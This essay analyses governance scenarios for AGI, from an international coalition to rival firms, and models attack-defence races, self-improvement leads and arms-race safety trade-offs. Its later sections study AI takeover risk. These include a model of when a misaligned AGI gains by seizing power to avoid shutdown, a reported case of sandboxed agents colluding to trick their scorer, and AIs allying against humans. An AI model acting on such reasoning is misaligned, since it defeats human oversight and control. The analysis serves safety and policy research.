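The proposed founders are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Together they have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought calls the choice unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Taiwan is not a founder, despite its central place in chipmaking, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join as an ordinary member.

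States that stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a promise that the coalition will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. States that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. Cooperating countries would together receive 10 per cent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent of the total equity unless it bought more.

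An excluded government could accept that share and still doubt the promise about its sovereignty, because nobody outside the coalition could enforce it if the coalition gained a decisive advantage. Forethought warns that fear of a world government could drive outsiders to steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that the likelihood of one project taking over could provoke rivals with nuclear weapons to strike first. Kill switches held by the founders would do little to reassure these rivals. A non-member would be safer with some control of its own, such as inspectors in the data centres or a veto over military use, but the US might then refuse to join.

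The opposite worry is that a coalition would fail to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on the forum version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it hard, if not impossible, for a multinational project to prevent this, and suspected that this alone could make the project undesirable. The coalition scenario could then turn into one of wide distribution before anyone had prepared rules for it.

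### From one authority to a network

Duettmann's scenarios range from unipolar to multipolar. At the unipolar extreme, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order through strict surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar extreme, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared protocols, institutions and norms. Her middle ground includes a few national projects, as well as companies and non-profits that run AI projects together.

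*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists dangers of both centralised and decentralised AGI. A single centre could fix its values permanently, stagnate, attract ruthless people to the top or miss deception by its own AI because too few outsiders test the system. Many centres could spread dangerous biotechnology, live under constant threat of a takeover or fail to coordinate. Duettmann thinks the multipolar scenario might prove less bad.

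A single range from one to many also leaves out some differences that the four questions cover. One multipolar vision she describes is Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems together do everything a single AGI could do. This divides the work between systems, but one company could still own them all.

Duettmann asked for more detailed multipolar scenarios, and her organisation, the Foresight Institute, has published two that could form parts of a decentralised, tool-based path. The scenarios, Tool AI and d/acc, come from its AI Pathways project, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them and rarely act on their own. Public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. The d/acc scenario is named after Buterin's plan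 to put protective technologies first, which he calls decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration in *d/acc* (2025). In that scenario, neighbourhood solar and battery systems keep working when the main grid fails, but poor communities cannot afford the several days of backup power that rich ones can.

Erkers discussed combining Tool AI and d/acc in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), but the two address different questions. Nearly all the experts the Foresight Institute interviewed liked Tool AI, at least for the near term. When a forum reader doubted that many people would support a permanent ban on AI agents, a project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that keeps the option of AGI open. Tool AI would therefore delay AGI and allow better preparation for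 it, but people would still have to choose between the six scenarios. The d/acc scenario is closer to wide distribution under enforced rules, if it includes the liability and regulation that Buterin wants.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The usual mistake is to compare the best version of one scenario with the worst version of another. Suppose an analyst scores outcomes from 0 to 100 and compares a coalition with a few rival firms, assuming for now that alignment works. The numbers here are invented.

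| | Good version | Bad version | Chance of the good version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 90 | 40 | 60% | 70 |
| Rival firms | 85 | 45 | 75% | 75 |

A supporter of the coalition could quote 90 against 45, and a supporter of the rivals could quote 85 against 40. The averages are much closer, and they depend on how likely each version is.

The analyst should also hold the chance of successful alignment constant at first. Suppose that both arrangements score 5 if alignment fails. With a 70 per cent chance of success for each, the coalition scores 50.5 overall and the rivals 54. If the analyst instead assumes 90 per cent for the coalition, because it can take its time, and 50 per cent for the rivals, because they are racing, the scores become 63.5 and 40. The coalition is now well ahead, and the change is due entirely to the assumption about alignment. The number of projects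 may well affect how carefully they work, but that claim needs its own evidence. The analyst should therefore add it as a separate step, so that readers can see how much difference it makes.

The comparison should also include a fast-progress and a slow-progress version of each scenario. CFG's Plateau combines decentralisation with slow progress, which gives people time to adapt. Comparing it with a centralised world undergoing an intelligence explosion would attribute the benefits of slow progress to decentralisation.

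Real arrangements also change over time. *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the British government's science office (GO-Science) prepared for testing policies, warns that its scenarios are not predictions and that the future may mix elements from all of them. A crisis could turn competition between firms into a national project, and a leak could end a national project's monopoly. Some people intend such a change from the start. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for an intermediate state of society from which people can steer towards a good future, and compares it to the convention that wrote the US constitution. Intelsat's founders concentrated votes at first and spread them later.

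An analyst should treat a path of this kind as a separate option and include the chance that the second stage never comes. In the example, suppose the coalition scores 85 if it hands over power as promised and 40 if it refuses. To match the rivals' 75, the handover has to be about 78 per cent likely, again assuming that alignment works. To judge whether it is that likely, the analyst needs to know who could still make the strongest member comply at the deadline.

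## Would control stay distributed after AGI?

A coalition that refuses to hand over power at the deadline has become a different arrangement from the one its founders planned. Any of the six scenarios could change in this way, so an analyst should judge each by how it ends as well as how it starts. Suppose a few rival firms score 75 out of 100 while they remain rivals, but one takes over after ten years and the score drops to 50 (invented numbers). The average is 52.5 over a century and barely above 50 over a thousand years. Ranking this arrangement at 75 would count only its first ten years. Concentrated arrangements can also break up, so an analyst should judge them the same way.

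### A race between attack and defence

In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the most explicit model of how one AI could end up without rivals. They assume that at least one AI seeks power strategically, and ask how likely it is that a single such system then shapes the future. The Center for AI Safety's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists no journal for the draft but does list one for another paper by the pair, so the draft has probably not been peer reviewed.

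The Lag-Attack-Defence model has four durations:

- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment an AI exists until it acts on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag** is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff than the first.
- **Attack time** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

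An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no completed defence. If the clock starts when the first AI begins its takeoff, that AI can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag, plus its takeoff time, plus its defence time. The first AI therefore ends up alone if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence,

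which simplifies to

attack < lag + defence.

Takeoff time doesn't affect the condition because it is the same for both AIs in the model, so a slower takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. The condition also favours the leader, because a rival that can defend exactly as fast as the leader can attack is still too late by the length of the lag.

Nobody knows the three remaining durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normally distributed quantity and calculate the probability that the condition holds. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The unit could be days.

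| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Close to 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

In the second case, lag plus defence time minus attack time averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. One AI ends up alone only if this total is above zero. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so this happens roughly three times in a thousand. In the first case, the average is +57 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, so the leader practically always wins.

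The model turns assumptions about time into a probability, and the two cases show that it can produce almost any probability. An analyst who uses it therefore has to defend the inputs. In another example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that someone who is confident that the lag will be months, while attack and defence take days, should put the chance of a lone winner at 92 per cent or more.

Current leads don't show whether control would stay distributed. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which would be fatal unless an attack took longer than that. But the two leading companies have overtaken each other within weeks, which suggests that the lag between them is much shorter. It is even harder to estimate how long an attack would take. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that defence probably takes longer than attack, at least while both sides invest little. However,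 *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the defender's advantages that attacks take time and that an attacker has to get through all the defences.

One of their examples shows that giving both AIs fewer resources can help the follower. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader just wins, because the follower isn't ready until 101. If fewer resources make attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower is ready at 126. The follower now defends in time because the attack time rose by 50 and the defence time by only 25, while the lag stayed the same.

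### Assumptions that favour a lone winner

The basic model rests on eight stated assumptions, plus the equal takeoff times. Most of them help the leader.

| Assumption | What could change without it |
|---|---|
| The first AI can only attack and the second can only defend | Little, according to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein |
| The leader attacks as soon as it can | It might hold back if failure is costly |
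| Each AI knows whether it is first | An AI that might be second has more reason to defend |
| There are only two AIs | The leader has to defeat every rival |
| An attack succeeds exactly when the defence is incomplete | Relative strength starts to matter, which could help the leader |
| There is only one round | Fear of later retaliation could discourage an attack |
| Neither AI knows what the other has decided | A follower that sees an attack coming can prepare |
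| Bargaining cannot prevent conflict | Trade or a binding agreement could be worth more than victory |
| Takeoff times are equal | A follower that needs longer, perhaps for safety work, is in effect further behind |

A rational leader compares attacking its rival with leaving it alone, so its decision depends partly on how bad a failed attack would be. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone 60, and a failed attack 20 (invented numbers). It should attack if its chance of winning is more than 50 per cent. If a failed attack would still leave it with 50, it should attack if that chance is more than 20 per cent. Sanctions, lost trade and retaliation could therefore protect a rival whose own defences are weak. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in nearly all cases where there is no substantial penalty.

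Having more rivals also helps keep control distributed. If a leader had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and the chances were independent, its chance of defeating them all would be 59 per cent with five rivals and 35 per cent with ten. Independence is doubtful, though, because systems that run on the same cloud software could all be defeated through the same flaw.

The assumption about bargaining is the most contentious. War destroys things both sides could have shared, so rational rivals ought to prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons why they may still fight: each side gains by misrepresenting its private information, or neither can trust the other to keep its word. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both apply to AI systems. A leader that extracts concessions today is stronger tomorrow and can still attack.

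Experiments with today's models offer a little evidence on bargaining and on the single round. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a game in which each player could attack the others. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. In the basic version, 27 of 52 wars began with simultaneous attacks. When the models could communicate, only 7 of 34 did, and the other 27 were one-sided attacks, the kind that the Lag-Attack-Defence model describes. These were chatbots in a simple game, so the results are little evidence of how superintelligences with something real to lose would behave.

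The model also leaves out what rivals might do before the leader's takeoff is complete. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses a theory called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence will sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage restrains everyone. Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage a rival, because it has no other way to compete. A state with nuclear weapons could also threaten something far worse than sabotage.

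By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that nobody can retaliate once the leader has AGI aligned with its wishes. The paper compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war makes each side more reluctant to strike first. In its model of the AGI race, greater expected damage doesn't have this effect, because a player that waits doesn't make a catastrophe less likely and loses everything if the other side succeeds. That conclusion follows if AGI gives the leader immediate and complete domination, but if the leader needs a year to find and disable its rivals' submarines, they can still deter it during that year.

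### What turns a lead into dominance

Treating an attack as only a question of timing overlooks how strong the leader has become. Whether a small lead in time becomes a large lead in power depends on four factors: the length of the lead, the returns to self-improvement, the time each round of improvement takes, and how well the leader can turn intelligence into power.

If capability doubles at a steady rate, a leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). The table shows this factor for a four-month lead, counted as 16 weeks.

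| Capability doubles every | The leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Four months | 2 |
| Two months | 4 |
| One month | 16 |
| Two weeks | 256 |

A lead by a factor of 2 is a commercial advantage, but one by a factor of 256 might be a military advantage. If the doubling rate then holds steady, the factor stays the same, because the follower reaches each stage four months after the leader.

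Whether the rate stays steady depends on the returns to self-improvement. If twice the capability produces improvements twice as fast, growth is exponential and the factor doesn't change. With diminishing returns, the factor shrinks. If capability grew with the square of time, for example, the leader would be 2.25 times ahead after a year and 1.15 times ahead after five. With increasing returns, the factor grows. If capability doubled each time the time left until month 24 halved, the leader would be 1.5 times ahead at month 16 and 5 times ahead at month 23. Such growth must hit a physical limit before month 24, but the leader might not need to reach that limit to take control.

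The evidence on returns is indirect. Each time developers multiply training computation by the same factor, a model's error falls by roughly the same amount, which points to diminishing returns. Progress has stayed fast partly because spending has risen so quickly, and it can't keep rising at that rate indefinitely. But nobody has observed an AI that does the whole job of improving its successor, and returns could be different then.

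The time each generation takes also limits how far a leading developer can pull ahead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a four-month lead allows about one extra generation. Faster coding wouldn't make much difference. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time between generations and AI makes it ten times faster, the cycle gets only 27 per cent shorter, because experiments, training and testing take as long as before. An AI that could learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around the model, would avoid part of this limit.

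For this reason, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research should come from the time between generations or the time capability takes to double. A laboratory can automate much of its coding without shortening either very much. In 2026, Mozilla put the doubling time for the length of task closed models can complete at 5.5 months, which is still much closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. Developers test new systems internally before releasing them, so public figures would show a sudden acceleration late.

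The leader still has to turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Hacking a competitor's training run might take days, but winning elections or buying up an industry takes years. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose in war, and would suffer losses even when it won. A military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, especially when it was new. This is a good reason to doubt that a twofold advantage would decide anything, but it is less reassuring about a 256-fold advantage, because no army has ever faced one.

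### Zuckerberg's remedy

Zuckerberg conceded that a self-improving system could outweigh everyone else combined. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, he added that laboratories can't avoid building one, because any that doesn't give its AI substantial computing power for self-improvement will fall behind.

If nobody else shared the 100-fold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg imagines, such a system would need just under 1 per cent of the world's computing power to do more work than all the rest combined. Meta owned roughly 10 per cent at the end of 2025, so about a tenth of its chips would have been enough.

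As a remedy, Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at around the same time and check one another. He also wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while using a large majority of it for goals people choose.

The second part works only if efficiency gains spread quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 80 per cent of the world's computing power and self-improving systems use the other 20 per cent. If the self-improving systems become 100 times as efficient and the gain doesn't spread, they hold about 96 per cent of the effective computing power. To match them, the systems that people direct must be at least a quarter as efficient, so they can be at most two doublings behind. That gives the laboratories two months to pass on improvements if efficiency doubles every month, but only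 four weeks if it doubles every two weeks. A commitment to share computing power doesn't limit this delay, which matters more than how the computing power is divided.

The first part depends on a close race, which is plausible while laboratories keep overtaking one another. But even if several self-improving systems balance one another, people may not stay in control. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that many AI systems can disempower humanity as completely as one can. Zuckerberg himself doubts that anyone can count on such systems to be benevolent. He proposes that laboratories monitor their systems' goals and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. By his own argument, though, a laboratory that pauses loses its place in the race, so the agreement would have to bind all of them before the harmful behaviour appeared.

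### Slower routes to one centre

Control could also become concentrated without an attack or a sudden jump. A large developer spreads the cost of training over more customers than a small one. If a model costs $10 billion to train, that comes to $20 per customer with 500 million customers and $200 with 50 million (again invented numbers). The larger firm can charge less or spend more on the next model, and either brings in more customers. Companies have usually slowed down as they grew, because departments pursue their own interests and information gets lost on the way to the top. Copies of one AI that share goals and exchange information directly might have much less of this problem.

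The same thing could happen between countries. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, notes that countries keep their relative sizes when they all grow at the same exponential rate. If the US and British economies both double every 30 years, for example, the US economy can stay eight times as large. After AGI, growth might accelerate for a time, and a country that was already ahead would then grow faster than the others and pull away.

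If two countries reach the same levels of output a year apart, the leader is ahead by exactly as much as it grew in the past year. At 3 per cent growth, the gap is hardly noticeable. If the leader's economy grew 99-fold in a year, doubling about every 55 days, it would be 99 times as large as the follower's. If the follower were the rest of the world combined, the leader would have 99 per cent of world output. Davidson thinks the leading country could exceed that share, but Forethought's summary adds that it would have to try hard to do so.

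Trying hard would include limiting what others can learn and buy. Existing companies are an obstacle for the leader, which could build factories much faster with help from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, or the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Both could demand a large share of the profits, or work with the follower if the leader tried to replace them. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought such obstacles mattered less. In his view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. He argued that spying and leaks work at human speed and would be too slow to help the others. But a small country that was visibly about to outgrow everyone would be easy to blockade.

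Forethought also considers resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and a country that controlled most of the solar system would dominate economically. If the competition for space is winner-takes-all, a country with 60 per cent of world output might end up with over 90 per cent of those resources. If it isn't, space could make a country's existing dominance permanent but not create it. Davidson thinks it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

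A lead in technology can keep growing for centuries. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that income per person in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. But Britain didn't end up ruling everyone, because other countries industrialised too. Several countries can remain powerful even as the gap between the leader and those furthest behind widens.

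Rivals can also combine against a leader. If the leader has 40 per cent of the power and three others have 20 per cent each, the leader can beat any one of them but not all three together. The three have to notice the danger in time, trust one another and act before the leader's share passes half. Ordinary diplomacy can manage this with doublings every few years, but with doublings every two weeks the alliance might form too late.

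Finally, the powers might give up their independence by agreement. A commenter on *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break. They would then act like a single agent whose goals are a compromise, weighted by how strong each party was when it signed. Such a pact could be both a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense and a form of decentralised AGI. An analyst should ask who signed, since people who had little power then might never get a chance to renegotiate.

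### Would a singleton last?

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. A singleton with that advantage would be hard to overthrow, but a multipolar world could still become a singleton later through shifts in power or by accident. This asymmetry worries supporters of decentralisation more than any single route to dominance, because distributed control has to last year after year and one successful bid for dominance would end it.

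Even a small annual risk adds up. If a distributed world has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a singleton, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three.

But singletons may not be permanent either. A ruler can die without an agreed successor, officials can split into factions, and copies of an AI can develop different goals as they learn different things. Distance would also make control harder. The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply from a colony there. A singleton could keep control by forbidding anyone to leave, or by sending only AI copies it trusted.

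If singletons do break up, the share of time the world is distributed in the long run depends on how often singletons form and how often they break up. If a distributed world has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a singleton, and a singleton has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of breaking up, the world is distributed about 9 per cent of the time (0.1 divided by 1.1). If the two chances were equal, it would be distributed half the time. AGI could make breakups rarer through better surveillance and loyal machines that never retire. Past empires are therefore a poor guide to how long a singleton would last, even though all of them broke up or shrank.

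### Adding durability to the scores

In the earlier comparison, assuming that alignment works, the rival firms scored 75 and the coalition 70. Suppose an analyst now makes these guesses about the rivals:

- There is a 30 per cent chance that self-improvement opens a very large gap before the others catch up.
- If it does, there is a 50 per cent chance that the leader can turn the gap into power in time.
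- If it can, there is a 60 per cent chance that it tries and nobody stops it.
- If there is no sudden takeover, there is a 25 per cent chance that control becomes concentrated slowly.

The chance of a sudden takeover is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. The chance that the rivals stay rivals is 0.91 × 0.75, or about 68 per cent. If a world controlled by one of them scores 50, the overall score drops from 75 to about 67.

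The coalition keeps its 70 in this example because its bad version already includes a member that seizes the data centres or refuses to hand over power, and subtracting points for that would count it twice. The coalition is now ahead by three points. To match it, the rivals would need an 80 per cent chance of staying rivals, so the analyst would have to put the risk of slow concentration at about 12 per cent rather than 25.

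## The risk that AI systems take control

The coalition's three-point lead over the rival firms depends on the assumption that alignment works. If alignment fails, AI systems with their own goals could take over, gaining decisive power and leaving people permanently without control. The number of systems affects this risk by changing how many can go wrong before people lose control and how much care competing developers take.

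### One ally or no enemy

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use their Lag-Attack-Defence model to estimate whether one AI would end up without rivals, and they argue that people should hope it doesn't. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity's ruler will share its values. If a large population of AGIs survives, about a tenth of them will share those values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because these allies could speak up for people. Even with few allies, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

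They also see a danger in having many AGIs. A long war between superintelligences could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AGIs were aligned with humanity. If such a war were likely enough, relying on a single AGI to be aligned might be safer, but they tentatively think it isn't.

In the thought experiment, nine-tenths of the large population would still be misaligned. Whether the aligned tenth is enough depends on how many AI allies people need. The table gives the chance that at least that many of ten AIs are aligned, if each one's alignment is independent of the others'.

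| Aligned AIs needed | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least 2 of 10 | 26% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| At least 6 of 10 | Below 0.1% | 38% | 99.8% |
| All 10 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 35% |
| One AI on its own | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, ten AIs are much safer than one when a single aligned AI is enough to prevent a takeover, but slightly more dangerous when three are needed. If each has a 90 per cent chance, ten are safer than one as long as eight aligned AIs are enough. The chance of having enough aligned AIs is 74 per cent if nine are needed and 35 per cent if all ten are, compared with 90 per cent when there is only one AI.

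The number of aligned AIs needed depends mainly on how much damage one misaligned AI can do before the others stop it. Every society contains some people who would harm others, and they rarely take over because everyone else can restrain them. If a misaligned AI needed factories and armies to do lasting harm, an aligned majority could probably restrain it too. But if it could release a disease that nobody could contain, every AI would have to be aligned.

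Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, conjectures that if even one of several AGIs would lose nothing by seizing power, it could start a conflict that draws in the rest. This is unproven because the paper's formal results cover only one AGI facing one human authority. In that model, the AGI compares the reward it expects while people can shut it down with the reward it expects after a takeover. Suppose it values each day of operation 1 per cent less than the day before, and people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each day. Cooperation is then worth about 50 days of reward, and a takeover is worth 99 days minus any losses from the attempt. The AGI does better by seizing power if those losses are less than about 49 days of reward.

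Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but it might fail if there are other powerful AIs. If a failed attempt left the AGI with nothing, it would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success, even if trying had no other downside. Rivals could therefore deter a misaligned AI as well as defeat it. Deterrence works less well on an AI that expects to lose everything soon anyway. If people had a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down each day, a 9 per cent chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

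### How many independent chances there are

The figure of 65 per cent for at least one ally assumes that the ten AIs succeed or fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI. But when people need all ten to be aligned, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of success is 35 per cent if the AIs are independent and 90 per cent if they succeed or fail together. Using the same training method for all of them is therefore a bad idea if the method will probably fail and one ally would be enough, but a good idea if it will probably work and a single enemy would be fatal.

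A billion copies of one model provide only one independent chance of an ally, however many people own them. An open-weight model that thousands of firms have adapted may provide little more, unless the adaptations change its goals. Separate developers add more independence, but they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train on much the same internet text. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being an ally, ten independent AIs give a 65 per cent chance of at least one. If the ten amount to only three independent chances, that falls to 27 per cent.

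AIs whose training had nothing in common could also fail in the same way. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so two AIs with different goals might both have a reason to seize power. More variety among developers wouldn't remove that reason.

An analyst can partly check whether two models fail independently by giving them the same tests and counting how often both fail. Suppose each fails 100 of 1,000 tests. If the failures were independent, both models would fail about 10 tests. If they both fail 60, most of their failures have a common cause. The tests have to be relevant, though. Two models that make the same mistakes in arithmetic may still differ in whether they deceive people when there is no sign that anyone is checking.

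### Deals that leave people out

An aligned minority also has to avoid being defeated by a coalition of the other AIs. Suppose ten equally strong AIs each control a tenth of the world's resources. Six of them could join forces, defeat the other four and end up with a sixth each. If the only AI that cares about people is among the four, people lose their ally. But each of the six has some reason to hesitate, because four of them could later turn on the other two in the same way.

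Competition between AIs doesn't protect people by itself either. Saklakov notes that two misaligned AGIs might work together against humans, or one might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents running in separate sandboxes had coordinated for days to trick the program that scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents all belonged to one company and had the same task, so the incident is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would collude. It does show that running agents separately isn't enough to keep them from working together, so an analyst should not count two AIs as independent guards just because they run on different machines.

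### Learning from failure

Another argument for many AIs is that people can try again. If no AI is much stronger than the rest, people and other AIs can shut down the first one that goes wrong and build the next one differently. Developers used this kind of trial and error to make chatbots behave reasonably well. If the first AGI immediately gains a decisive advantage, its developers have only one attempt.

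Suppose each new AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, and a misaligned one has a 10 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm before people catch it. If people replace each misaligned AI they catch, they have a 91 per cent chance of reaching an aligned AI before a catastrophe. If a misaligned AI instead has a 50 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm, their chance falls to 67 per cent. Both are better than the 50 per cent chance from a single attempt.

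In a decentralised world, developers keep building new systems after one of them has built an aligned one. If each new system independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible takeover, a thousand systems have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Repeated attempts therefore help only if the aligned systems people have already built make later failures easier to contain. A single project can also learn from failure by testing weaker versions first, though no such test would show how the AI behaves once nobody can stop it.

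### The race to build it first

These calculations treat the chance of alignment as fixed, but competition may lower it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of this effect. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

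A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is s × e ÷ µ for each unit of safety given up. The cost is that its AI is less safe if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The benefit and the cost balance when

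s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so expects to bear less of the cost of its own carelessness. Since the formula contains e × n, halving the enmity reduces the risk by as much as halving the number of teams.

More information also increases the risk in most cases. The table uses the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2.

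| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | Chance of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to cut back on safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

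Extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When µ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe if it tries hard enough, so in the model a team without rivals never causes a disaster. In reality, a lone project might take every precaution it knows and still fail. The model therefore shows only how much danger racing adds.

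### Later models of the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, question the claim that more information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, two states race and the weaker one can win through luck. Its chance of winning depends on m, a measure of how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the stronger state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent if m is 10.

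When both states' capabilities are published, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is almost enough to win the race. They give the Manhattan Project as an example of a race that ignorance made worse. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

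Hostility also affects the state that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the weaker state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker state isn't very capable.

Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that each decide when to stop developing AI for good. When the danger is low compared with the profits, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. This matches what two heads of AI companies said in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such a deal would be hard to enforce.

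If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though possibly later than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes because neither expects the other to respond in time, and they always will if they trust each other too little. Faster monitoring can make things worse for firms with moderate trust, because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

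### Rivals as inspectors

Competition also gives firms a reason to find each other's failures. A company gains customers if it shows that a competitor's AI deceives its users, and one company's accident warns all the others. Suppose a developer has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in its own AI, and three rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 86 per cent. A single project would have to arrange outside scrutiny deliberately, and its leaders might not want to hear the results.

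Rivals can find flaws only in systems they can test, and the most dangerous AI may be one that a developer uses internally to improve its next model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a firm's internal capabilities as visible only after a delay, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. Even if rivals do find a flaw, a developer that fears losing its lead might quickly correct the visible behaviour without fixing the cause.

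### How much of the race is left after AGI

The race to build the first AGI comes before any arrangement for controlling it, so the analyst shouldn't count the danger of that race against decentralisation after AGI arrives. A coalition that wins the race has taken the same kind of risk as a firm that wins it. Only competition that continues after that point should affect the comparison.

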